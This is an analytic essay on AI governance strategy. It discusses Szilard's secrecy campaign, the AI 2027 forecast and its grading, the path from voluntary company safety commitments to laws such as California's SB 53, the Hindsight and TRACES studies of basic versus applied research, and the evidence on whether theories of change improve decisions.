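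In December 1938, chemists in Germany split the uranium atom. In a letter quoted in OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, Szilard wrote that the news revived "all the hopes and fears" he had felt in 1934 and 1935. He now knew which material to study and that he needed to measure how many neutrons each split atom released. He also knew which physicists were likely to publish the answer. He had been thinking about chain reactions for five years, so he could act at once.

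Szilard asked other physicists to keep their results secret, and those in the United States, Britain and Denmark agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France refused and published. According to MIRI, his paper led several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts had probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have mattered much because the Germans were far behind for other reasons. Wellerstein thinks the campaign's main effect, which nobody had planned, was to get physicists used to reviewing papers for security before publication. That practice grew into the secrecy system of the wartime bomb project.

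Szilard's best-known success, the 1939 letter he and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt, probably mattered less than people think. It led to a small committee that paid for experiments. Wellerstein told Grace that the turning point was a 1941 British report, which concluded that the United States could build a bomb without great difficulty. The committee's chairman did not pass the report on, and a British visitor had to persuade American science administrators in person. Wellerstein doubts that the bomb would have come much later without the letter, though he admits this is speculation.

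Listing only the letter and the bomb project that followed gives Szilard far too much credit. His early work is better evidence for generalised advantage than for long-range planning, since it prepared him for a discovery he had not predicted. It is also a single case, and people remember it because Szilard turned out to be right about the main idea, whereas they don't study physicists who spent the five years from 1934 preparing for a discovery that never came.

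### AI 2027 as a test

Szilard had a general idea and got the details wrong. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, instead makes detailed, checkable predictions in a story about AI development from 2025 to 2027. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the story, AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, and in 2027 become good enough at programming to speed up AI research itself.

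Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team could not find a scenario that followed events all the way through in a way they thought plausible. They wrote theirs forwards, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and adding one period at a time until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and did it again. "We weren't trying to reach any particular ending," they write. Co-writer Daniel Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that they wrote it as their best guess, with no particular lesson in mind, although the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the prose several times to make it more engaging. Readers have to take the team's word for this, and people who already expect AI to be dangerous may steer a story towards danger without intending to.

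The title also misled many readers. When the scenario came out, its writers thought 2027 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI that can match people at nearly everything, but they thought it more likely than not that this AI would arrive later. Both can be true because 2027 could have a 20 per cent chance, more than any other year, while 60 per cent of the probability lies after 2028.

MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* also points out that the story is unrealistically smooth. Any particular surprise, such as a war or a financial crash, is unlikely, so the most likely single story leaves it out, even though at least one surprise will probably happen. If twenty independent events could each delay AI and each has a 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one happens is 64 per cent. MIRI therefore predicted that the scenario would look too fast in hindsight. A planner's causal map has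 the same problem, because it shows the plan working and leaves out the accidents that could delay it.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the things it could measure went at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event that the scenario placed two years after publication would take about three years.

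That average combines different results. One of the graders said in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that the AI companies' revenue was running ahead of the scenario. The grading averaged revenue with company valuations, however, and the combined score was only 80 per cent. One of the lowest scores was for how much AI speeds up research. The writers later explained that their starting estimate was too high because they published before METR, a group that measures what AI models can do, reported that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. By late 2025 they thought the speed-up was about the size they had originally estimated for the start of the year, so AI Futures Project says this part of the grading may be too harsh.

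The pace may not stay at 65 per cent either. In "Q1 2026 Timelines Update" (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of task an AI model can complete was doubling every four to four and a half months, whereas METR had measured a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025. A forecast that was too fast for one year could therefore still be right that progress is speeding up.

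This was a respectable result for a detailed forecast, but it covers only one year, and the forecasters graded their own predictions. The predictions for 2025 were also the easiest in the scenario, because they concerned existing companies and trends already under way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a reason not to infer too much from early success. Two people can expect the same scores on AI tests and still disagree about when AI will match human abilities, if one of them thinks the tests measure those abilities badly. Correct predictions about test scores would not show which of them is right about the later steps.

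A planner can use such a scenario without believing it. If her audit law would take effect in 2030, she can ask how useful it would be if AI research sped up sharply in 2028. She may decide to start with something faster, such as a voluntary agreement with the companies.

### From voluntary commitments to binding rules

Many people in AI governance hoped that such agreements would lead to law. In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House they would, among other things, test their models before release and protect them from theft. The companies said the commitments would last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. That September, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

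Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the idea of such policies, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (October 2023) that he did not think they could replace regulation, because some companies would probably not adopt them and nobody would oversee them adequately. But he thought that companies adopting them would make effective regulation more likely, and said he would have significant reservations if he believed the opposite. On this view, companies would try out safety policies, outsiders would press them to improve, and governments could build on this work when writing rules for everyone.

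Parts of this path came true. Other companies published similar policies. In 2025, California passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York passed its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois now has an AI audit law. The European Union's Code of Practice also calls for a safety framework, much like the ones companies had been writing voluntarily. Following the Code is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, including through fines.

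Christiano's doubts about voluntary promises were justified too. In February 2026, Semafor reported in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. California's law did not prevent this, because it requires a company to follow its own framework but lets the company change that framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

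It would have been much harder to predict where the rules would come from. The companies made their 2023 commitments to the US government, which took a first step towards binding rules that October, when President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. On 9 September 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI was still calling for mandatory national rules. Three weeks later six companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, so after three years the federal government was again relying on voluntary commitments. The EU, meanwhile, had postponed its separate duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

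None of this proves that the commitments caused the laws. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament voted for duties on the developers of general models in June 2023, a month before the companies went to the White House. The commitments therefore can't explain why Europe decided to regulate AI. ChatGPT became famous in late 2022 and may have done more than any company policy to bring about both the commitments and the laws. Voluntary commitments may even have slowed legislation by giving politicians a reason to wait.

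The commitments more plausibly influenced what the rules contain. Lawmakers could have required a government licence for every large model, but California and the European code's drafters asked companies for safety frameworks, a kind of document that hardly existed before 2023. The resemblance suggests influence, though both could have borrowed the idea from older industries in which companies write safety plans for a regulator. Settling the question would require reading the early drafts, asking the people who wrote them where the idea came from, and finding out what they would have proposed if no company had published a policy.

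## Whether basic or applied research is the better route to impact

California's SB 53 grew out of both companies' safety policies and years of research on more basic questions, such as which AI models are likely to be dangerous and how to tell in advance. People choosing a job or a grant in AI governance have to decide whether they would do more good working on questions like these or on the wording of a bill.

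*The longtermist AI governance landscape* places the possible jobs on a spectrum. Strategy research, at the foundational end, looks for high-level goals that would clearly make a good outcome more likely. Tactics research looks for plans to reach those goals. Policy development turns a plan into a precise request that an official could act on. Advocates then work out who should make the request, to whom and when, and civil servants or company staff put the policy into practice. Clarke leaves field-building off the spectrum because it adds people to the field rather than working on the problem directly.

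One rule for deciding which developers a safety law should cover can be traced from basic research to a bill. Research on scaling laws found that language models improve fairly predictably as developers use more computing power to train them. If the worst dangers come from the most capable models, a sensible goal is to influence the few companies that can afford to train them. One plan is to identify these models by the amount of computation used in training. This requires a specific threshold, and California's legislators chose 10^26 operations in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, which also set a training-cost threshold of $100 million.

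Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He asked a group of experts to study the matter, and their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advised combining computing power with other measures. SB 53, which he signed that September, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but reserves its heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A practical objection to one bill thus became a question for researchers, and the next bill resembles their answer.

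Clarke noted that insight sometimes flows backwards like this, and that people might revise a policy as they learn from advocating it. In 2022 a commenter on his post doubted that any idea in AI governance had yet gone from strategy research to implementation. The threshold is now a plausible example, although many of the people who worked on it were not particularly interested in the very long-term future.

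### Targeted and exploratory questions

Clarke also divides strategy research by how much the researcher knows about its use. Targeted research is meant to help answer another question already known to matter. For example, estimating the brain's computing power helps to forecast transformative AI. Exploratory research will probably be useful, but the researcher can't yet say for what. Someone might study China's industrial policy, for instance, because it is likely to bear on several strategic questions.

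Research can be exploratory or targeted regardless of how broad its question is, though people easily confuse exploratory research with research on a broad question. A researcher could spend a month finding out which Chinese officials approve subsidies for chip factories, a very narrow question, with only a vague idea of who would need to know. Another could ask how much existential risk advanced AI poses in total, a very broad question, because a foundation has to divide its budget between AI and pandemics next spring. Clarke recommends narrow questions, especially to junior researchers, because they are easier to answer, but researchers can follow that advice in either exploratory or targeted work.

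Targeted research usually comes from reasoning backwards. The planner starts from a decision, asks what it depends on, and finds something nobody knows. Exploratory research is closer to working forwards. People who object that nobody can plan research as a programme have this kind in mind.

Applied work doesn't have to start from a goal either. A think tank may respond to a government consultation on AI simply because it has a lawyer free. Clarke gives reasonable arguments for working on plans before anyone has shown that the goal is a priority, including that researchers learn from the work and gain credibility. This reasoning is much like Dafoe's field-building model. So a funder who wants work with a clear path to impact can't assume that applied research will have one.

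### Choosing the goal or getting it done

The best argument for strategy research is that success can be harmful if the goal is wrong. Suppose a policy would do an amount of good *V* if its supporters have judged it correctly, and the same amount of harm if they haven't. If *q* is the chance that they are right and *s* is the chance that the government adopts the policy, its expected value is:

s × (2q − 1) × V

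If a good policy gains V and a bad one loses V, a policy with a 20 per cent chance of adoption and a 55 per cent chance of being good has an expected value of 0.02V. Strategy research that raises confidence in the policy to 60 per cent doubles that to 0.04V. Advocates would have to double the chance of adoption to achieve as much. At 50 per cent confidence, the expected value is zero whatever the chance of adoption, so advocacy is worth nothing. But if supporters are already 90 per cent confident, another five percentage points raises the expected value by only an eighth, and advocacy is worth far more than further research.

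These figures are invented, but they illustrate why people who agree about the value of research in general can disagree about what to do now. Someone who doubts that slower AI progress is good should want to study the question before campaigning, while someone already convinced will think further study wastes time.

The answer to a strategic question can affect many policies at once. Clarke points out that if AI progress comes in a sudden jump, only a few actors are likely to matter, so most of the value of governance will come from influencing them. If transformative AI is close, slowly growing a large field of experts looks less promising. One good answer could redirect the work of dozens of people. But good answers have been rare, as Muehlhauser found after hundreds of hours of trying.

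People who favor applied work can reply that a policy often succeeds or fails on details that strategy research never reaches. Clarke gives the example of a subtle loophole that makes a regulation useless. Finding such loopholes requires talking to the people who will enforce the rule and those who will try to get around it, and he notes that policy work involves more of these conversations and less solitary thought than research does. Legislators also vote on a bill when it comes up, even if the relevant strategy research is unfinished. And if nobody in the field has worked on a bill before the most important decisions arrive, they will have to learn how to do it while those decisions are being made.

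A policy adopted too early may be hard to undo or may block a better one. Clarke therefore thought in 2022 that most applied work should build general capacities, such as governments' ability to monitor AI development, though people should still push for specific ideas that were obviously good. That advice now looks less cautious, because an agency that can monitor all AI projects can also be used to control them, and whether such control is good is itself a strategic question.

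Several organisations have shifted towards applied work in the past two years. Coefficient Giving has moved towards filling specific gaps, partly because of shorter timelines, and IAPS writes standards that fit particular laws. MIRI's 2025 agenda is mostly a list of research questions, but many concern how to design its "off switch", because MIRI has already settled on a halt.

Forethought still does largely foundational research. In its 2026 paper on short timelines, it examines which futures people should plan for, and the answer would affect nearly everyone else's choice of project. MIRI's choice to design a halt makes sense given its confidence about the goal. A researcher who is unsure whether a halt would help has no good reason to join that work just because other people have moved on from the question.

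### Weapons, tape recorders and the length of the look-back

AI governance has too few completed cases to show whether basic or applied research has more impact. Governments that fund science have faced the same choice for much longer, and some tried to settle it by tracing useful results back to the research they drew on.

The best-known attempt is the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969). The US Department of Defense wanted to know whether its spending on research had improved its weapons. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 systems, including the Polaris missile, a torpedo and a transport aircraft, and looked in each for technology that its predecessor lacked. They traced this technology back to "events", each a new idea and the work that first tested it. They described 710 events and thought a longer search would have found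 two to three times as many.

The results favoured applied work. In 61 per cent of the events, the researchers were trying to meet the needs of a specific system. More than 85 per cent of the events in technology came after someone working on an application had defined the problem. Sherwin and Isenson, who ran the project, reported in *Science* in 1967 that undirected science, meaning research done only to extend knowledge, accounted for 0.3 per cent of the events, or about two out of 710.

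The study's design made this result almost inevitable. The teams looked only at work done since the Second World War, a period of about twenty years. They also counted only what was new since the previous generation of each weapon, which excluded any science that both generations relied on. Engineers used Maxwell's equations every day, for example, but the teams did not record them as an event. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering conceded that nobody could draw a valid conclusion from the project about the long-term value of undirected research. It also doubted that people who simply wanted a smaller, tougher amplifier could have invented the transistor without knowing any wave mechanics.

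The National Science Foundation, which funds much undirected research, commissioned a reply, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It traced the research behind five civilian innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique). It did not limit its search to the previous twenty years, and some of the research events it counted date from the 1850s. About 70 per cent of the events were "nonmission" research, done for the sake of knowledge, and such research peaked twenty to thirty years before the innovation.

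The TRACES figures show how much the result depends on how far back a study looks. Twenty years before an innovation, 70 per cent of the nonmission events had already happened, compared with 38 per cent of the mission-oriented ones. Suppose there were 100 events, of which 70 were nonmission and the other 30 had the same timing as the mission-oriented ones. A researcher who looked back only twenty years would find 21 nonmission events and about 19 others, so the shorter period alone would reduce the nonmission share from 70 to 53 per cent.

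That is a large effect, but it still leaves the TRACES figure far above Hindsight's. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from what the two studies chose to trace and how they labelled it. An entirely new device may depend more on new science than an improved missile, which needs a lot of engineering. TRACES also stopped at the moment of innovation, so it left out later engineering. Each of its teams classified its own events without a detailed common scheme, so the same experiment could have been labelled "technology" in one study and "nonmission research" in the other.

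Each study also reached a conclusion that suited its sponsor. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, calls the Defense Department's work an attempt at objective analysis and accuses the National Science Foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit it. The criticism of TRACES is fair, since five hand-picked innovations are a poor sample. But Hindsight had no control group either, and the weapons it studied were not a random sample of useful technology.

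Hindsight's finding about delays may be more useful to AI governance than its percentages. The study separated basic research done to solve an assigned problem from basic research done to extend knowledge, which is close to Clarke's distinction between targeted and exploratory work. Research on assigned problems took about nine years to appear in a weapon, while some of the research done to extend knowledge took twenty or more. Policy research should be faster, because it doesn't have to be turned into hardware. Still, someone who expects the crucial decisions within five years has a reason to prefer targeted questions, even if she thinks exploratory research does more good in the long run.

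### Medical advances and the projects nobody traced

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps argued for basic research in medicine in *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976). They asked physicians to choose the ten most important advances of the previous thirty years in treating the heart, blood vessels and lungs. With help from consultants, they then picked 529 key articles that had made the advances possible. In 41 per cent of the articles, the scientists had not been working on a clinical problem. Comroe and Dripps counted an article as clinical if it mentioned a clinical interest even briefly, so their definition of non-clinical work was strict.

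Their choice of articles is harder to defend, because it relied on judgement and they were openly arguing for basic science. In 2003, Jonathan Grant and colleagues tried a similar exercise on the care of newborn babies, using citations to find the earlier research, and found that basic research made up a much smaller share.

Even a perfect version of these studies would be biased, because tracing policies back to their origins finds only the research that succeeded. Suppose a foundation traces ten good policies and finds that seven depended on basic research and three on applied research. It may conclude that it should fund more basic research. But if it had funded 700 basic projects and 30 applied ones, only 1 per cent of the basic projects led to a good policy, compared with 10 per cent of the applied ones.

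Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat avoided this in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017) by starting with grants, including those that led nowhere, and looking for links to patents. They examined more than 365,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2007. About 10 per cent led directly to a patent, and about 30 per cent produced an article that a later patent cited. Grants for basic research were about as likely to be cited in a patent as grants for applied research.

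This is better evidence than the tracing studies provide on whether funders should prefer basic or applied research, and it suggests that they can learn little from the label. It is still limited, because a patent may be worthless, and patent lawyers may cite articles the inventors never used. Also, the NIH exists to improve health, so even its basic researchers were probably closer to a practical problem than a philosopher asking what humanity should want from advanced AI.

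A funder of AI governance could copy the method on a small scale by listing every grant she made in 2022 and asking whether each one changed anyone's decision. She would have to interview people, because citations don't show when a report changed a minister's mind. The Hindsight teams found that interviews and old files introduce their own bias. Companies readily supplied evidence of their contributions to the Minuteman missile, while government laboratories had lost staff and records and had less reason to help. Similarly, a think tank with a communications department will be better able to recount its part in a new law than a researcher who left the field in 2023.

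How far back one looks would matter as much as it did for weapons. Someone who traced SB 53 back only to 2025 would give much of the credit to Newsom's experts. If she went back to 2023, she would find the companies' safety policies, and if she went back another ten years, she would find people arguing that very capable AI might be dangerous. She couldn't tell from any of this which kind of work to fund next, because a new researcher can't be the first to make those early arguments.

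A more useful lesson is that strategy researchers can work independently of any particular bill while keeping in touch with the people who draft them. In the areas of science that mattered most to the weapons, such as transistors and inertial guidance, most of the research was independent of any particular weapon. But the people guiding it knew in detail what design engineers were struggling with, and new knowledge usually reached those engineers through personal contact.

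It also isn't always obvious which projects have failed. The Hindsight report mentions the Navaho missile, which never entered service but supplied a great deal of technology for other weapons. SB 1047 failed to become law in 2024, but its threshold reappeared in SB 53 a year later. A funder who counted only enacted laws would have recorded SB 1047 as a loss.

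## Evidence on whether theories of change improve decisions

Organisations that have a theory of change may simply be better run than those that don't, so comparing the two groups would not show whether theories of change work. A good test would start with similar research groups and randomly choose which of them write a theory of change. The others would spend the same number of hours on ordinary planning, so that time spent thinking could not by itself explain a difference in results. After three years, judges who didn't know which groups had written one would look at which projects each group had dropped and whether anyone had acted on its findings.

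A trial of theories of change would have to be large. If 30 per cent of groups influenced an important decision without a theory of change and 45 per cent did so with one, researchers would need about 320 groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is probably more groups than AI governance could supply. No such trial appears to exist in any field, and the closest experiments involve people who run small businesses.

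### Experiments with entrepreneurs

*Does a Theory-of-Value Add Value?* (Agarwal, Bacco and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 151 Tanzanian agribusiness entrepreneurs to one of two training courses. Both courses took 24 hours over about three months and taught people to test their ideas with interviews, surveys and cheap prototypes. One also taught them to write down, before testing anything, a causal account of why the business should create value.

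The teachers used the example of an entrepreneur who wants to sell bottled gas to city households that cook with charcoal. She first lists possible reasons they don't already use gas. They may not know it is cleaner, they may not be able to afford it, or they may have nowhere to refill a cylinder. Each reason calls for a different business. She then runs tests and finds that families could afford the gas but not a whole cylinder at once, so she lets them pay as they go. This is much like writing an assumption beside an arrow on a causal map and then checking it.

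Agarwal and colleagues estimate that learning to write the causal account raised an entrepreneur's total profits by $1,494 over the study, in a country where the average annual income is about $1,100. If the extra lessons made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred experiments. The estimated gain in revenue was similar, at $1,548, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. These figures leave out four projects with very large sales, three of them in the group that learned to write the account. The gains were larger among the most successful businesses, so a typical entrepreneur may have gained less than the average.

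The experiment gives no sign that, as supporters hope, writing a theory of change exposes projects that lead nowhere. Seven entrepreneurs gave up their projects in one group and eight in the other, although a moderate effect could easily go undetected with so few cases. The groups differed more in how they changed their plans. About three-quarters of each group changed something, but those who had learned to write the account were 20 percentage points more likely to change both the basic idea and practical matters such as how they reached customers. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that these coordinated changes explain the profits.

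This is encouraging evidence for reasoning about causes before collecting data. But these entrepreneurs got quick feedback from customers, which AI governance lacks. The habit also began to fade about two months after the course ended, judging by research assistants' ratings of how well each entrepreneur had set out a theory.

A British field experiment with 261 entrepreneurs, *When do Entrepreneurs Benefit from Acting Like Scientists?*, found that the effect of a "scientific approach" to decisions depended on how developed the business already was. Owners with settled strategies used it to fine-tune them, while owners of less developed businesses reconsidered their basic plans. The experiment tested the whole approach, so it cannot show how much the written theory contributed. If research organisations behave similarly, a funder should expect the approach to benefit a new think tank differently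 than one that has spent ten years on a single policy.

### What published theories of change contain

Most of the other evidence comes from health. *Using theory of change to design and evaluate public health interventions* (Breuer, Lee and colleagues, 2016) reviews 62 papers that describe how people developed a theory of change or used it to design, run or evaluate a programme. In late 2013, the reviewers searched research databases, funders' websites and other sources for work that used the phrase "theory of change". They screened 566 abstracts, read 200 articles in full and checked another 65 reports from outside the journals.

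Of the 62 papers, 49 included some information about how people had developed the theory, but Breuer and colleagues found that most papers gave little detail. One did set out a twelve-step process for planning children's mental health services, including who took part in each step and what they decided. Another mentioned its theory of change only in the abstract and briefly in the discussion. Breuer and colleagues did not count how many papers described the method fully, and they did not rate the papers' quality because evaluators have no agreed standard for it.

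Forty-four papers showed or described the theory of change itself. Of these, 40 stated the programme's intended long-term change and 33 explained the sequence of steps, but only seven stated the assumptions that had to hold for the programme to reach its goal, and only four gave indicators of progress.

A newer review, *Improving child health service interventions through a Theory of Change* (Jones, Paterson and colleagues, 2023), suggests only a little improvement. It examined 38 studies, nearly all published after the earlier review. Seven explained step by step how people had developed the theory. Ten (26 per cent) stated assumptions, compared with 16 per cent in the earlier review. Even that rise may not be real, because the newer review included only studies with several of the expected parts of a theory of change, and stated assumptions counted as one of them. Only two studies mentioned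 involving the people the programme was meant to help.

These reviews measure what people published, so they may miss careful lists of assumptions that teams kept but journals had no room for. Other researchers still can't learn from unpublished lists. Burchett, French and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Developing a theory of change*, when they tried to work out from published evaluations how programmes to improve teenagers' access to contraception have their effects. Few of the evaluations presented a theory of change, so the researchers relied heavily on remarks in the introductions and discussions.

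The evidence for the causal links in a theory of change is also often unclear. *Integration of evidence into Theory of Change frameworks in the healthcare sector* (Romão, Setti and colleagues, 2023), written for the World Health Organization, reviewed how planners use research when they write a theory of change. None of the 18 studies it included gave a thorough account of which methods to use. Planners consulted the people involved, searched the literature or used their institution's own data, usually without explaining their choice of method.

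*Theorising Theories of Change in International Development*, a conceptual chapter by Cieslik and Leeuwis of Wageningen, argues that when planners do cite evidence, they usually mean trials of similar projects. A trial can show that a project worked in one place without showing why. For example, village meetings might be meant to spread a new farming tool by teaching people about its benefits. A trial might find that more farmers bought the tool, even though they bought it because the village head did. A planner who copied the meetings in a place without a respected head would get worse results. Cieslik and Leeuwis want planners to draw on social science and local knowledge as well. AI governance planners have little choice but to use sources other than trials, since nobody has run trials of treaties between nuclear powers.

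### Whether organisations use them

Even a good theory of change can't help an organisation that never looks at it again. Of the 62 papers Breuer and colleagues reviewed, 18 described using the theory to design the programme and 49 to evaluate it. In one case, researchers used it to find out what kept medicines from reaching community health workers in Ethiopia, Malawi and Rwanda, and then to choose remedies. But only two papers explicitly described using the theory to choose what to monitor while the programme was running, which surprised the reviewers because aid agencies promote the method for that purpose. Only four identified a point where the theory had failed. In the newer review, 10 of the 38 studies discussed revising the theory over time.

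*Evaluating theory of change to improve the functioning of the network* studies a single international network for improving the care of mothers and newborns. The network wrote a global theory of change at the outset, but the evaluators could not tell how much it had guided the network's work or monitoring. Countries rarely reported on some of the theory's main parts, and the evaluators concluded that nobody was doing that work. They suggested that each country develop its own version, perhaps guided by the global one.

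Among organisations that mainly produce research, those in agriculture have the most experience with theories of change. CGIAR, an international partnership of agricultural research centres, ran a programme on climate change and food security from 2008 to 2021. Thornton, Cramer and colleagues describe in *Theories of Change for Transformation* how the programme began with logframes, tried theories of change in six new projects in 2013–14, and extended them to every project a year later.

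The method affected decisions there. Managers scored each project every year, giving heavy weight to what other people had done with the research, and used the scores to help decide whether a project should continue. Researchers were expected to divide their effort equally between working with the people who would use the results, doing the research, and helping those people apply it. In West Africa, the programme's leader credited the theory of change with prompting partnerships with mobile phone companies and rural radio stations in Senegal, which sent climate information to farmers.

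Thornton and colleagues found that a plan worked better when it named a particular partner, such as one supplier instead of "the private sector". A single supplier might change how it buys food, and a researcher can find out who makes that decision. They also thought some work didn't need a theory of change. Research on crop genes might gain little from one, whereas breeding a drought-resistant variety would gain a lot, because breeders need to know which traits farmers want. An AI governance organisation could make the same distinction between exploratory research and a proposal for a specific regulator.

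The programme spent staff time and money on this, which was hard to justify for short projects. Some funders complained that the plans had become too complicated, or that nobody had thought hard about the last step, which was whether the changes in what people did left anyone better off.

It is still unknown whether all this made the research more useful. The account comes largely from people who worked on the programme, and they write that a robust evaluation is "still some way off". The first six projects had won a competition for funding, so they would have been a poor comparison with the rest. The programme also introduced training, a new reporting system and annual scoring alongside the theories of change. If its research did become more useful, the cause may have been the rule that researchers spend a third of their time with the people who need their results.

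### Five plans from AI safety and governance

There is even less evidence in AI governance. The table compares a convenience sample of five published plans. Dafoe led the Centre for the Governance of AI when he wrote his plan, but it describes the whole field, not only his centre. The table omits the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy because its *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* maps other people's views and is not a plan for the institute.

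| Plan | Date | Form | Direction | Stated assumptions or targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dafoe** | 2020 | Text | Forwards, from skills, knowledge and trust | Perhaps 80 per cent of the value lies outside the research product |
| **Convergence Analysis** | By 2020 | Diagram without arrows | Unclear | Readers have to infer how the boxes are linked |
| **Apollo Research** | 2023 | Text | Forwards, from each kind of audit | Eight listed assumptions, such as that regulations require independent audits |
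| **London Initiative for Safe AI** | After it opened in 2023 | Causal graph | Forwards, from support for researchers | Aims for two years, with checks on fellows every three months |
| **Machine Intelligence Research Institute** | 2025 | Text | Backwards, from avoiding extinction | A halt is the most credible way to avoid extinction and needs an "off switch" |

Only one of the five plans clearly works backwards from a goal, three work forwards from the present, and one could be either. This is weak evidence of how people think, because a team can reason back from a goal and then present the result in the order events should happen. With only five plans, one more could also change the proportions noticeably.

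A more useful difference between the plans is how easily an outsider could check them. For example, an outsider can see that Apollo Research's first assumption has only partly come true, since Illinois has an AI audit law but the White House accord is voluntary. A diagram without arrows contains no similar assumption to check.

The plans alone don't show whether anyone used them. Convergence Analysis probably did use its plan, since it later organised its programmes around its theory of change. To find out whether the other organisations used theirs, an evaluator would need to compare each original plan with later impact reports and look for dropped projects or revised assumptions.

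Organisations in health and agriculture use theories of change, though more often for evaluation than to steer work under way. Published theories of change are often poor, especially on assumptions. Nobody has measured their effect on research organisations, and the best experiment tested a related method on businesses. Poor use would also make any effect harder to detect. If half the groups assigned to write a theory of change in the imagined trial wrote one and then ignored it, the difference would shrink from 15 percentage points to 7.5, and researchers would need about 1,240 groups instead of 320.
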